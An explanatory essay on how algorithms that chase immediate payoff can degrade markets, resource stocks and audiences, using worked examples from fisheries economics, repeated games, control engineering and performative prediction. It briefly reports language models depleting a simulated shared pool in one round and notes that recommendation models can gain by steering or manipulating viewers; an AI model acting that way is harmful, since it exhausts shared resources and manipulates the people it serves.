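# Short-term optimisation and long-run system stability in the design of deployed algorithms

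## What is traded when an algorithm puts immediate payoff before the stability of its system?

Short-term optimisation means choosing actions for the payoff they bring soon, without counting their later effects on the system that supplies the payoff, which may be a market, audience, network or resource. Software often does this. A video site ranks clips by the chance of a click in the next few seconds, a trading program buys because the price is about to rise, and the network software in a phone decides from moment to moment how fast to send data. Each of these programs slightly changes the system it acts in.

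An algorithm that puts immediate payoff first can reduce its system's capacity to yield later payoffs. That trade can be worthwhile, and sometimes there is no trade because the system doesn't respond to the algorithm. A rain forecast doesn't affect the rain, for example, but a forecast about people can change what they do. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of research on predictions that alter their own targets, trace this point to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an economic forecast with enough authority would move the economy and so change the outcome it described.

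### The basic terms

An algorithm's *objective* is the quantity its designers build or train it to maximise. A navigation app's objective might be the minutes a driver saves. A *payoff* is what the algorithm or its operator gains from one action or one round, like a day's takings at a market stall.

The *horizon* is how far ahead the consequences of an action count in the objective. A tenant with a month left on the lease has little reason to mend the roof, and an owner who means to stay for twenty years has plenty. Many objectives have no sharp cut-off and shrink later payoffs gradually instead. The *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 usually written γ, says how much a payoff one round later is worth now. Someone who would swap 100 euros next year for 90 today has a yearly discount factor of 0.9, and for that person 100 euros ten years away count for about 35. With payoffs r₀, r₁,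 r₂ and so on, the objective becomes

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

At γ = 0 only r₀ remains, and the algorithm is *myopic*.

An *equilibrium* is a state in which no participant can gain by changing only its own behaviour. For example, drivers choosing between two roads to the same town spread out until both roads take equally long, and then nobody saves time by switching. The word also describes a system that has stopped changing, regardless of what the people in it would prefer.

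*Stability* is a system's tendency to stay within acceptable bounds and return to them after a small disturbance. For example, if an open door cools a room by two degrees, the thermostat brings the temperature back. *Resilience* is the size of disturbance a system can absorb before it changes into a different state. A household with three months' savings can get through two months without wages, but after six it may have lost the flat.

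An *externality* is a harm or benefit to others that the person causing it leaves out of their objective. A driver who joins a crowded motorway considers her own delay but not the seconds she adds for everyone behind her. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010), an introduction for the International Monetary Fund, describes most externalities as indirect effects, not captured by prices, on what other people can consume or produce.

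### What people mean by "stable"

Writers on algorithms borrow the word "stable" from several fields, and the fields don't agree on it.

IEEE's *Power system stability* defines stability as a power grid's ability to regain an operating equilibrium after a physical disturbance, with most variables still bounded and the bulk of the system intact. The definition combines two requirements, returning to equilibrium and staying within bounds, and a system can meet one without the other. A voltage may return to normal after a spike high enough to burn out equipment. Some forest insect populations stay within bounds without settling at an equilibrium, rising and crashing for centuries without dying out.

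When people draw on a stock, "stable" often means only that the stock still exists. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) measures survival time, the number of months that a simulated fishery, pasture or river stays above a collapse level. It also measures how much the users harvest and how evenly they share it, which is necessary because survival time does not reflect the size of the surviving stock. Under the simulation's rules, a lake with 20 tonnes of fish that yields 10 tonnes a month lasts as long as a lake with 100 tonnes that yields 50.

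Stability has its own meaning in machine learning, which Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Performative Prediction*, the paper that founded the field of the same name. A model is performatively stable when it is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so that retraining on those data gives the same model back. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) calls such a model a fixed point of retraining and contrasts it with the performatively optimal model, which has the lowest loss (the usual measure of prediction error) once its effect on the data is counted.

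Suppose a video site's model predicts that visitors will like cooking clips, so it puts those clips at the top. Visitors click on what is at the top, and next month's data confirm the prediction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this kind of stable point, where retraining leaves the model unchanged, to an echo chamber, because the data never contradict the model even if a better model exists. The model's stability indicates very little about the audience. Half the visitors could leave, and retraining would still change nothing if the rest kept clicking in the same proportions.

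### A pool that five users share

The simulation by Piatti and colleagues is simple enough to work through by hand, and *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same arithmetic. Five users share a pool that holds at most 100 units. In each round, each user privately chooses an amount, and all five take their amounts at the same time. Whatever they leave then doubles, up to the cap. If the pool falls below 5 units, it is gone for good. The game lasts 12 rounds.

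Because what they leave in the pool doubles, the five users can take half of it each round without shrinking it. From a full pool of 100 units, they take 50, or 10 each, and the other 50 grow back to 100 for the next round. Over 12 rounds they harvest 600 units, or 120 each.

Suppose each of the five users takes 20 units instead. Everybody's payoff in the first round doubles, but the pool is then empty, so they get nothing in the remaining eleven rounds. Their total is 100 units out of a possible 600, which Piatti and colleagues score as an efficiency of 16.7 per cent. Several of the large language models they put in the users' place scored exactly that.

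Nobody could miss a collapse in the first round. Smaller excesses are harder to see:

| Each user asks for | Pool at the start of each round | Harvest over 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 100 every time | 540 |
| 10 | 100 every time | 600 |
| 11 | 100, 90, 70, 30, then empty | 195 |
| 12 | 100, 80, 40, then empty | 160 |
| 20 | 100, then empty | 100 |

Users who ask for 11 units receive 10% more than the sustainable payoff for three rounds. An algorithm that learned only from those payoffs would rate 11 above 10 until the fourth round, when only 6 units per user remain. The stock starts to fall after the first round, but the algorithm would miss this earlier sign because the payoff does not include the stock.

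If one user takes 20 while the other four stay at 10, the group takes 60, leaves 40, and starts the next round with 80. To refill the pool they must again leave 50, so they can take only 30 between them instead of 50. If they share that reduction equally, each gets 6 instead of 10. Over the two rounds, the greedy user gains 10 and loses 4, ending up 6 better off. The other four lose 4 each, or 16 in all, which leaves the group 10 worse off.

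A fixed quota of 10 each also has a weakness. If an accident removes one unit from the full pool and the users keep asking for 10 each, the pool goes 99, 98, 96, 92, 84, 68, 36, and they empty it in the seventh round. The pool is not resilient under this quota, because it survives only if nothing ever goes wrong. At 9 each, it recovers from any loss smaller than 10 units (from 91 it climbs through 92, 94 and 98 back to 100), but the users give up 5 units of harvest a round, or 60 over the game. Users who watch the stock and adjust can get this safety while giving up far less harvest. After the loss of one unit, they take 49 between them and leave 50, and the pool is full again.

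A stable pool is valuable only for what it will yield in later rounds, and round 12 is the last. The group therefore does best by taking 50 units in each of the first eleven rounds and everything in round 12, for a total of 650. Yuan and colleagues likewise observe that, for their own agents, exhausting the resource at the last moment is optimal when the end is fixed and known. A myopic algorithm treats every round as the last, so emptying the pool in round 1 is optimal for its objective. How patient the users must be for restraint to benefit them depends on the discount factor and on what each expects the others to do.

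### Four routes to harm

Short-term optimisation can damage a system in four ways.

- Delayed depletion: the algorithm runs down a stock whose decline reaches its payoff only later, as happens to users who ask for 11.
- Costs that fall on others: the actor collects the whole gain and bears a part of the damage or none of it, so most of the damage never enters its objective.
- Feedback into the algorithm's own data: its output changes what people do, and retraining then treats the changed behaviour as a fact about the world.
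- Simultaneous reaction: many algorithms respond to one signal at the same time, and together they cause a movement that no single one of them would have caused.

A real case may involve several of these problems at once, but it helps to distinguish them because they need different fixes. A longer horizon brings delayed depletion into the objective. It does much less about harm to others, which the objective can omit however long the horizon is. Algorithms that share the same forecast of the system can also still interfere with one another. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give an everyday example in which a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it, and the road fills up.

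Yuan and colleagues prove that if two agents each pick one of eight targets at the same moment, without communicating and with the same probabilities, they will pick the same target at least one time in eight. Improving the underlying model cannot lower this minimum. It can be lowered only by something that makes the two agents choose differently, such as a role that each of them acts on.

### Who sets the objective and who pays

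A single owner of the pool who took 10 units too many would bear the entire loss of 20 units of harvest. For that owner, the problem is an engineering one of measuring the stock and lengthening the planning horizon. If five users share the pool, each bears only a fifth of the loss, and the operator of a deployed algorithm may bear even less.

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Rethinking Optimization*, distinguish the people who set an algorithm's objective and constraints from those who live with effects that the objective omits. Both groups can belong to the same company. In one of their examples, a firm assigns staff time slots at the water cooler to reduce waiting. The employees count as outsiders to the optimisation because the formula omits their interest in talking to each other.

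In another of their examples, which is closer to the pool, company leaders maximise this quarter's revenue, price times units sold, subject to a marketing budget, the stock on hand and a minimum price. Customers learn to hoard during discounts and buy less in between, and competitors face a less stable market. The leaders' revenue calculation includes none of these effects, although some of them will affect the firm in a later quarter.

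Nokhiz and colleagues call the cause "immediacy of interests", and distinguish it from ignorance (nobody knew about the effect) and error (somebody assumed something false). Their position paper relies on worked examples rather than measurements from firms, and they concede that how a case is classified can depend on the organisation's priorities. The distinction still matters for choosing a remedy. Better data and models could plausibly correct ignorance and error, but a firm that prioritises quarterly results may already understand the consequences, and a better model will only help it sell more that quarter.

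In *Externalities*, Helbling (2017) counts externalities among the main reasons governments intervene in the economy, because market outcomes may be inefficient when private costs differ from the costs to society. In the pool example, a charge of 1.6 units on every unit a user takes above 10 would make the greedy user bear the full cost. A user who took 20 would gain 10 units, lose 4 and pay 16, ending up 10 units worse off, which equals the group's loss. No user can impose this charge alone, so someone needs the authority to see what each of the five takes, set the rate and collect the charge.

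## Does a longer planning horizon protect the system?

If an algorithm degrades its system because its objective gives too little weight to later payoffs, increasing that weight may help. Whether it does depends on how fast the system recovers and how many others draw on it.

In the pool of 100 units, taking 60 in a round instead of 50 gains 10 units now and loses 20 in the next round. A user who owns the whole pool and has a discount factor of γ values that loss at 20γ today, so she benefits from taking the extra 10 only if γ is below 0.5. The threshold is 0.5 because each unit left in the pool becomes two by the next round. If the stock grew by only 10% a round, she would need a discount factor above 0.91 to leave the extra units in the pool.

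One of five users keeps the whole gain of 10 but bears only 4 units of the loss, so overtaking leaves that user better off if 10 is more than 4γ, which is true at every discount factor γ up to 1. If n users share the loss equally, overtaking leaves the user better off whenever γ is below n/2. With two or more users, this is true at every discount factor below 1.

### The most profitable stock

Few real stocks double every round regardless of their size. Fisheries economists often use logistic growth, in which a stock of x grows each year by

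F(x) = rx(1 − x/K)

Here K is the largest stock the water can support and r is the growth rate when fish are scarce. If K = 100 thousand tonnes and r = 0.5, growth peaks at a stock of 50 thousand tonnes, which adds 12.5 thousand tonnes a year. That is the largest catch the fishery can repeat indefinitely, known as the maximum sustainable yield.

Economists usually describe patience with a discount rate, δ, which works like an interest rate. A higher rate means less patience. Rates of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.6 correspond to yearly discount factors of about 0.95, 0.74 and 0.55.

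Suppose that catching fish costs nothing, the price never changes, and a sole owner holds the stock at x by catching each year's growth. She considers catching one extra tonne and banking the money. If the price is p, the bank pays her δp a year in interest. The stock is now a tonne smaller, which lowers her yearly catch by F′(x) tonnes, worth pF′(x). She gains by taking extra tonnes as long as the interest exceeds the lost catch, and she should stop when they are equal. The price cancels out, leaving

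F′(x) = r(1 − 2x/K) = δ

and therefore

x* = (K/2)(1 − δ/r)

The mathematician Colin Clark drew out the uncomfortable implication in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* (1973). The table applies the formula to an owner who starts with a full stock of 100 and can sell any surplus at once. Amounts are in thousands of tonnes of fish, and the last three columns give present values.

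| Discount rate | Most profitable stock | Yearly catch | Value of that plan | Value of holding the stock at 50 | Value of catching everything now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 45 | 12.4 | 302.5 | 300 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 8 | 106.7 | 91.7 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 70.8 | 100 |

At a discount rate of 0.6, the owner maximises profit by fishing the stock to extinction, even though she understands the biology correctly. The stock never grows faster than 50% a year, however few fish remain, while her money grows at 60%, so she earns more by catching every fish and banking the proceeds. Munro and Sumaila (2015), in *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics*, note that Clark also gave a stricter condition, a discount rate above 2r, which 0.6 does not meet. But when catching fish is free, a rate above r is enough.

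In 1962 the economists Crutchfield and Zellner concluded that a private owner would never push a stock below the level of maximum sustainable yield, whatever the discount rate. In Clark's model, the owner does so at any discount rate above zero. Slow breeders are in the most danger, and Clark applied the argument to blue whales, whose numbers grow slowly compared with the return on other investments. At the same discount rate, a stock that recovers quickly can survive while one that recovers slowly is wiped out, so whether a discount factor is "long-term" depends on the system's recovery rate.

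### What harvesting costs change

Fish usually become harder to catch as they become scarcer. Suppose a boat catches 1% of the stock each year, and a year of running it costs as much as 200 tonnes of fish are worth. When the stock is 100,000 tonnes, the boat lands 1,000 tonnes and makes a good profit. At 20,000 tonnes it lands 200 and breaks even, and below that it stays in port.

The owner now has a second reason to leave fish in the water, because a denser stock makes the rest of the catch cheaper. Clark, Clarke and Munro (1979), in *The Optimal Exploitation of Renewable Resource Stocks*, call this the marginal stock effect. If c(x) is the cost of catching a tonne when the stock is x, the rule becomes

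F′(x) − c′(x)F(x)/(p − c(x)) = δ

The added term is positive because c(x) falls as the stock grows. With the boats just described, the most profitable stocks at the three discount rates rise from 45, 20 and 0 to about 57, 44 and 35. Fishing the stock to extinction is no longer the most profitable plan at any of these rates, and at the lowest rate the owner keeps more fish than the maximum sustainable yield requires.

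This is more reassuring for some species than for others. Sinn (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction. Comment on Smith*, argues that the case for optimal extinction rests on special assumptions about harvesting, and that under more ordinary ones even a very slow-growing species should survive. But Diekert (2013), in *Lecture 7*, a set of university course notes, points out that some fish form schools that stay just as dense as the population shrinks. The last school then costs about as much to catch as the first, so rising costs no longer protect the remaining fish. Munro and Sumaila describe a continuing dispute between Clark's group and economists who claimed in 2007 that real fisheries face no threat of profitable extinction, even at high discount rates.

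Boats can also stop fishing too late, because some populations die out once they fall below a minimum size. *Open Access and Extinction* (Berck, 1979) proposes a general model in which extinction depends on whether that minimum is above or below the smallest stock worth exploiting. In the example, if the minimum viable stock were 25 thousand tonnes, the population would already be too small to survive when boats stopped at 20 thousand. Cropper's *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* adds that, with such a minimum, a sole owner who starts with a small enough stock does best to harvest all of it regardless of the discount rate, because too little is left to make waiting worthwhile.

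Operating costs may limit overuse less in software than in fishing. An email costs almost nothing to send, so a company can keep profiting from a mailing list long after most of its readers have stopped opening the messages.

Planning for the long run can also require harsh short-run measures. Clark and colleagues show that if previous users have run the stock far below its best level, the most profitable policy in the simplest case is to close the fishery completely until it recovers. An algorithm with the same objective would stop harvesting, which few operators would tolerate for long. If the owner has already bought boats that she cannot resell, their purchase price no longer affects her decision, so fishing looks cheaper and her best stock level is lower.

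### Patient users who cannot keep others out

Clark's model has an owner who controls who fishes, but the Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon had already studied fisheries without one. *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics* (Parent, Mouysset and colleagues, 2024) traces his theory to fieldwork on Prince Edward Island in 1951, where he found that landings had not risen for years although the numbers of traps and fishermen had grown substantially. In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (1954), Gordon attributed most of what people called "depletion" or "overexploitation" to open fisheries yielding no rent, meaning no income beyond the cost of fishing.

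The boats from the last example illustrate his argument. A fleet of 20 holds the stock at 60,000 tonnes. Each boat lands 600 tonnes a year and spends the equivalent of 200, so the fleet makes a profit of 8,000 tonnes. A 21st boat would reduce the stock to 58,000 tonnes and every boat's catch to 580. The newcomer would earn 380 tonnes after costs, so it has good reason to join. The other 20 would lose 20 tonnes each, or 400 in all, leaving the fleet as a whole worse off.

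A newcomer looks at the average catch per boat, but the fleet's interest depends on how much the extra boat adds to the total catch. Boats keep arriving as long as the average catch more than covers a boat's costs. They stop at 40, when the stock is down to 20 thousand tonnes and each boat lands 200 tonnes, which covers its running costs but leaves no profit. Together, the 40 boats catch a third less fish than the original 20 did.

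None of this depends on the skippers' discount factors. A skipper who stays in port to let the stock recover leaves the fish for others to catch, and if the fishing improves, new boats arrive until it is no longer worth coming. Hartwick, in a working paper for Queen's University in Canada, argues that free entry to any common property uses up whatever one user tries to save. Diekert shows that a sole owner with an infinite discount rate would also fish until no profit remained, so forty skippers who care deeply about the future can leave the stock in the same state as a single owner who disregards it.

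### Restraint that depends on other people's restraint

So far, the other users have patiently cut back when one user took too much. If they interact repeatedly, they can instead make their restraint depend on what others do.

Game theorists study this with the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by being selfish whatever the other does, but both do worse if both are selfish than if neither is. Two apps that send notifications to the same people can face this dilemma. If both hold back, people keep reading and each app earns 3 a week. If only one floods people with notifications, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. If both do, people ignore most of the messages and each app earns 1. The usual letters for these payoffs are R = 3 for mutual restraint, T = 5 for the temptation to break it, P = 1 for mutual punishment and S = 0 for the app that holds back alone.

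Suppose each app holds back until the other floods once, and then floods forever. Continued restraint is worth R/(1 − γ). Breaking it brings T once and P in every later week, worth T + γP/(1 − γ). Restraint is at least as good if

R ≥ (1 − γ)T + γP

which rearranges to

γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

Restraint is worth more than breaking it at a discount factor of 0.9 (30 versus 14), but less at 0.3 (about 4.3 versus 5.4).

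Slow detection has much the same effect as impatience. The calculation assumes that each app notices the other's flooding after a week. If detection takes three weeks, the flooder collects 5 three times before the punishment starts, and the required discount factor rises to 0.79.

The five users of the pool can similarly threaten to empty it as soon as anybody takes too much. The most tempting way to break restraint is to take everything at once. While the other four take 10 each, the fifth can take the remaining 60, whereas restraint is worth 10/(1 − γ). Restraint is worth at least as much if γ is at least 5/6, or about 0.83. The five users therefore need more patience than a sole owner, who needed a γ of only 0.5, and they also need to watch each other and carry out the threat.

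A family of results known as the *folk theorem* generalises the point. Roughly, if players are patient enough and can observe one another's actions, they can sustain in equilibrium any feasible pattern of average payoffs that gives each player more than it could secure against the others' worst treatment. Mutual restraint produces one such pattern. In another, the first app floods every third week and the second always holds back, giving them averages of 3.67 and 2. The second app accepts this because it would otherwise get 1. Permanent flooding by both also remains an equilibrium at every discount factor, so patience makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. Restraint between competitors can also harm outsiders, as when patient pricing algorithms keep prices high.

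The arrangement fails if everyone knows in advance which round is last. In week 12 of 12, no later punishment is possible, so both apps flood. Restraint in week 11 therefore can't secure restraint in week 12, so they flood in week 11 too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier week, back to week 1. It also applies to the pool. In the last round, all five ask for everything and get a fifth each, so anyone who takes an extra unit in the round before gains 1 and loses only two fifths of a unit later. A sole owner would lose 2, so she waits until the last round to empty the pool.

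Uncertainty about the end restores some of the incentive for restraint. If there is always a 10% chance that this round is the last, each player multiplies its discount factor by 0.9. Restraint can survive if the product is still above the threshold.

### Horizons in learning algorithms

In *reinforcement learning*, an algorithm learns by trial and error which actions bring the most payoff over time. Its designers usually choose the discount factor, γ. A constant payoff of 1 per round has a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ), which engineers call the *effective horizon*. It is 10 rounds when γ is 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999.

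Even with a discount factor close to 1, the planning horizon can be short if each round is short. Suppose a video app chooses a clip every ten seconds and uses a discount factor of 0.99. Its effective horizon is under 17 minutes. If a user watches for an hour a day and cancels her subscription after a week, about 2,520 clips separate the first choice from the cancellation. Discounting shrinks the loss to about a hundred-billionth of its size (0.99^2,520) in the value of that first choice. The app could therefore show clips that drive her away within the week with almost no effect on its objective.

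Raising the discount factor can also cause problems, because the algorithm then relies more on forecasts of distant payoffs. Lu and Prins (2023), in *An Online Optimization-Based Decision Support Tool for Small Farmers in India*, simulated a greenhouse over one year, with a decision every 14 days. At each step, their program updated its price estimates, made a new plan, and carried out only the first action. With low discount factors, the plans were steady but favoured cucumbers, which sell for less. Medium values produced a successful harvest of beetroot, a riskier and more valuable crop. With high values, the plans changed so much between steps that the program kept replacing crops before they were ready. In August, for example, it planted aubergines and then replaced them with green peppers.

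In a simulated greenhouse, the program postponed harvests under the setting that gave future harvests the most weight. A plausible explanation is that a program with a high discount factor loses little by waiting, so a small change in forecast prices can make a different crop look better. The result is a useful warning, although it does not come from a farm trial.

Designers can also drop discounting and maximise the *average reward*, the payoff per round over an indefinitely long run. In Clark's fishery, when harvesting costs nothing, this leads to a stock of 50 and the maximum sustainable yield, as does a discount rate of zero. Maximising the average also avoids the video app's problem, because a permanent loss lowers the average however late it begins.

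The long-run average ignores anything temporary, though. Taking 60 units from the pool once, then 30, then 50 forever has the same average as taking 50 throughout, and so does wasting the first thousand rounds before taking 50 forever. Many average-reward methods also assume that the algorithm can return to any situation it has left. A pool that has fallen below 5 units never recovers, so an algorithm that empties it while learning cannot apply what it has learned.

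### Planning over a short window

Control engineers often cannot plan over the whole future of a *plant*, the machine or process under control. With *model predictive control*, a computer plans a limited number of steps ahead, carries out the first, measures the result and plans again. Even if each plan is the best one for its window, the sequence of first steps can be disastrous.

Consider a chemical reactor whose temperature error doubles every minute without cooling. Its controller plans one minute ahead and minimises the square of the next error plus three times the square of the cooling, which is expensive. With no cooling, an error of 1 degree grows to 2 degrees and the sum is 4. The sum is also 4 with a full degree of cooling, but 3 with half a degree, so the controller applies half a degree and the error becomes 1.5 degrees. A minute later, the same calculation leads to an error of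 2.25 degrees. Although every decision is optimal for its one-minute window, the error reaches 58 degrees after ten minutes.

A *terminal condition* repairs this by putting a value or a limit on the plan's final state. If the controller counts the square of the next error ten times instead of once, to roughly reflect the penalty from that error over all later minutes, it chooses about 1.5 degrees of cooling. The error then shrinks to 0.46 degrees and then to 0.21, even though the window is still one minute long. Looking two minutes ahead would also have stabilised this reactor, but a window long enough for one plant may be too short for another.

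Engineers can also protect the plant by requiring every plan to end in a region where a simple backup controller is known to keep it safe. After the computer carries out the first step of a plan, it can still follow the rest of that plan and then switch to the backup, so it always has at least one safe plan. In a widely used survey from 2000, David Mayne and colleagues set out how a terminal cost, a terminal region and a backup controller together guarantee stability, provided that the model is accurate and the plant can reach the region from where it starts.

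A suitable terminal condition for the pool is "leave at least 50 units". A completely myopic owner who obeys it takes 50 every round. The designer needs to know what state the system must be in, but the algorithm doesn't have to look any further ahead.

### Which routes to harm remain open

A longer horizon works best against delayed depletion. It can prevent this depletion if one operator controls and measures the stock and uses a discount factor that is high enough given how fast the stock recovers. A terminal condition on the stock can also prevent it.

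A longer planning horizon does little about costs that fall on others, because a discount factor only rescales payoffs that are already in the objective. Repeated dealings can bring some of these costs into the objective, but only when the people harmed can detect the harm and retaliate. Two apps that send notifications may restrain each other, but the users who receive the notifications can respond only by leaving.

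A longer planning horizon also does little about feedback from the algorithm's outputs into its own data. A model that treats people's behaviour as given doesn't estimate how its outputs will change them, so the discount factor can't take those changes into account. If the designers add that estimate, the algorithm can avoid harming its audience, but it can also gain by manipulating them.

Even with a long planning horizon, an algorithm can lead many users to act at the same time. Lu and Prins warn that their program would give farmers in the same area similar advice because they grow similar crops with similar yields. Different starting conditions in the simulation also rarely changed the program's recommendations. If many farmers followed it, they would bring the same crop to market in the same week and push the price below the forecast that had justified planting it.

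## Where does a model settle when it is retrained on the effects of its own decisions?

When people react to a model, its predictions can get worse, and operators often respond by retraining it on newer data. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that predicts which borrowers will default and charges high-risk applicants more interest, which makes them more likely to default. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, add that applicants may change their payment patterns to look safer.

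In each cycle, the bank deploys a model, people respond to it, and the bank fits the next model to data on what they did. Perdomo and colleagues describe the response with a *distribution map*, D(θ). The model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, are written θ, and D(θ) is the distribution of data that arises when a model with those parameters is in use.

Write R(θ, D) for the average loss of model θ on data from distribution D. In this notation, a performatively stable model θₛ satisfies

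R(θₛ, D(θₛ)) ≤ R(θ, D(θₛ)) for every θ

and a performatively optimal model θₒ satisfies

R(θₒ, D(θₒ)) ≤ R(θ, D(θ)) for every θ

The stability condition compares all models on the data that θₛ produced, while the optimality condition judges each model on the data it would produce. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that the bank can check stability by retraining once on its own data, but to confirm an optimum it would have to know how every other model would perform after deployment.

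### A worked example

Suppose a video site decides how prominently to show cooking clips. Call the prominence θ and viewers' appetite for the clips z. The site's loss is

θ²/2 − θz

Showing the clips pays more when the appetite is larger, and θ²/2 is the cost of crowding out other clips. A negative loss is a profit. Viewers also develop a taste for what they see, so

z = 1 + eθ

with e = 0.25. When the site retrains, it treats z as fixed, and for a fixed z the loss is lowest at θ = z. Starting from θ = 0, the site measures an appetite of 1 and sets θ to 1. The appetite rises to 1.25, the site follows, and θ settles at 1.33 with a loss of −0.89.

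The site could do better. Substituting the viewers' response into the loss gives

(1/2 − e)θ² − θ

which is lowest at θ = 2, where the loss is −1. Retraining would abandon this optimum. At θ = 2 the appetite is 1.5, and on those data a θ of 1.5 appears to have a loss of −1.125. Once the site deploys it, the appetite falls to 1.375 and the actual loss is −0.94. Each further round looks like an improvement on the latest data and makes the result worse.

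The outcome depends heavily on e:

| e | θ over the first four retrainings | Stable θ | Optimal θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1, 1.25, 1.31, 1.33 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1, 1.75, 2.31, 2.73 | 4 | as high as possible |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | none | as high as possible |
| 1.5 | 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.13 | −2, but retraining moves away from it | as high as possible |

When e is above 1, each change in prominence causes a larger change in viewers' appetite, so the corrections grow with each round of retraining and the process diverges.

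### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues proved a general condition for convergence that depends on three quantities:

- The *sensitivity* e of the data to the model. If two models differ by an amount d, the data they produce differ by at most ed. The paper uses the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the points of one distribution to obtain the other.
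- The *smoothness* β of the loss. This limits how much the slope of the loss, as a function of θ, changes when a data point moves by one unit.
- The *strong convexity* m of the loss, which is its minimum curvature. When m is large, the loss rises steeply on both sides of its lowest point, so the best model moves little when the slope changes.

If e < m/β, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining approaches it from any starting point. Changing the model by d moves the data by at most ed. That changes the slope by at most βed, which moves the best model by at most βed/m. Each round therefore multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most βe/m. In the cooking example, β and m are both 1, so at e = 0.25 the distance shrinks to a quarter each round.

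Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. Suppose a school helps every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating is below one half, and pupils graduate only if they get help, which always works. If the model predicts a chance of 1 for every pupil, nobody gets help and everyone drops out. The retrained model predicts 0, so everyone gets help and graduates, and the next model predicts 1 again. This example adapts an abstract one by Perdomo and colleagues, in which no single stable model exists. The sensitivity is unlimited at the cut-off because a tiny change in the prediction there reverses the outcome.

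Retraining can also settle when the theorem does not guarantee it. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender using 18,357 records from a public credit data set, and let borrowers alter three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines, to lower their predicted risk. In one set of runs, the lender adjusted its model by a single small step per round. Every sensitivity they tried was above the theoretical limit for that method, but the model still converged at the lower sensitivities and diverged only at the higher ones. The simulated borrowers followed a formula, so the simulation provides no evidence of how sensitive real borrowers are.

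How often a model is redeployed also matters. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) compares deploying a new model after every data point with collecting many points first. Frequent deployment generally worked better when people responded weakly to the model, while waiting worked better when the response was strong.

Their running example is another self-defeating traffic forecast. Say the journey takes 30 minutes in dry weather, rain adds 10, and each minute the forecast goes above 30 keeps enough drivers away to shorten the journey by half a minute. On a rainy day, a forecast of 40 minutes leads to a journey of 35. Retraining then lowers the forecast to 35, which leads to a journey of 37.5. Further retraining zigzags towards 36.7, where the forecast matches the journey and is both stable and optimal.

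### Why a stable model can be a poor one

The traffic forecast only has to be accurate, whereas the video site also profits from a larger appetite for cooking clips. Its loss is equal to

(z − θ)²/2 − z²/2

The first term is the prediction error and the second rewards a large appetite. Retraining treats z as fixed, so it removes the error but does not account for the reward. At the optimum, the site shows more cooking than viewers want and accepts an error of 0.5, because this raises their appetite from 1.33 to 1.5. A site can lower its loss by fitting the model to people as they are, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call *learning*, or by changing people, which they call *steering*.

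Steering outcomes can reduce a model's error even when accuracy is the only objective. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which predicting a higher chance of a yes-or-no outcome makes that outcome slightly more likely. With one choice of numbers, the stable model predicts 75% for a group in which 75% have the outcome. The optimal model predicts 83%, although only 77% have it. Its prediction is further from the actual rate, but its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because an outcome that happens 77% of the time is easier to predict than one that happens 75%.

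The gap between a stable model and an optimal one can be much larger. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this gap is at most 2Le/m, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the data. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) showed in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that this limit can be too loose to be useful, and that the only stable model can be the worst one available.

A small change to the cooking example shows how retraining can approach the worst model. Let the appetite be z = 0.75θ, so that viewers' only taste for cooking clips is the one the site creates, and let θ lie between 0 and 2. The loss after viewers respond is −θ²/4, so θ = 2 is best and θ = 0 is worst. A site that starts at θ = 2 finds an appetite of 1.5 and lowers θ to match. The appetite then falls to 1.125, the site lowers θ again, and θ keeps shrinking towards 0. The sensitivity is below 1, so the convergence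 theorem guarantees that retraining converges to this worst model. The limit of 2Le/m is 3, which is wider than the whole range of θ.

Miller and colleagues also use the echo-chamber comparison. It fits this site, whose only data comes from viewers it has shown less and less cooking.

### Aiming for the optimum

To find the optimum, the operator needs to know how people would respond to models it has not deployed. One approach is to deploy slightly different models, compare their losses and move in the better direction. This requires no theory of how people respond, but it takes many deployments. It reliably reaches the optimum only if the loss after the response, R(θ, D(θ)), is convex, since otherwise the search can get stuck in a local minimum. Miller and colleagues proved that this loss is convex for e up to m/(2β), half the limit for convergence, if the response also meets a regularity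 condition. In the original cooking example, this threshold is e = 0.5.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a method by Meena Jagadeesan and colleagues that learns more from each deployment. The operator can use the data produced under one model to calculate how any other model would have scored on that data. If the operator also knows an upper limit on e, it can bound the gap between that score and the other model's true loss after deployment. It can therefore rule out some bad models without deploying them.

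Miller and colleagues' method first estimates the response and then optimises against the estimate. In the cooking example, two deployments are enough. The appetite is 1 at θ = 0 and 1.25 at θ = 1, so e must be 0.25, and the optimum 1/(1 − 2e) is 2. This works only if the response is a straight line and the site can measure it without noise. If the site estimated e as 0.35, it would choose θ = 3.33 and get a loss of −0.56, much worse than the −0.89 from plain retraining. The break-even estimate is about 0.31, so overestimating e by a quarter cancels the benefit over plain retraining.

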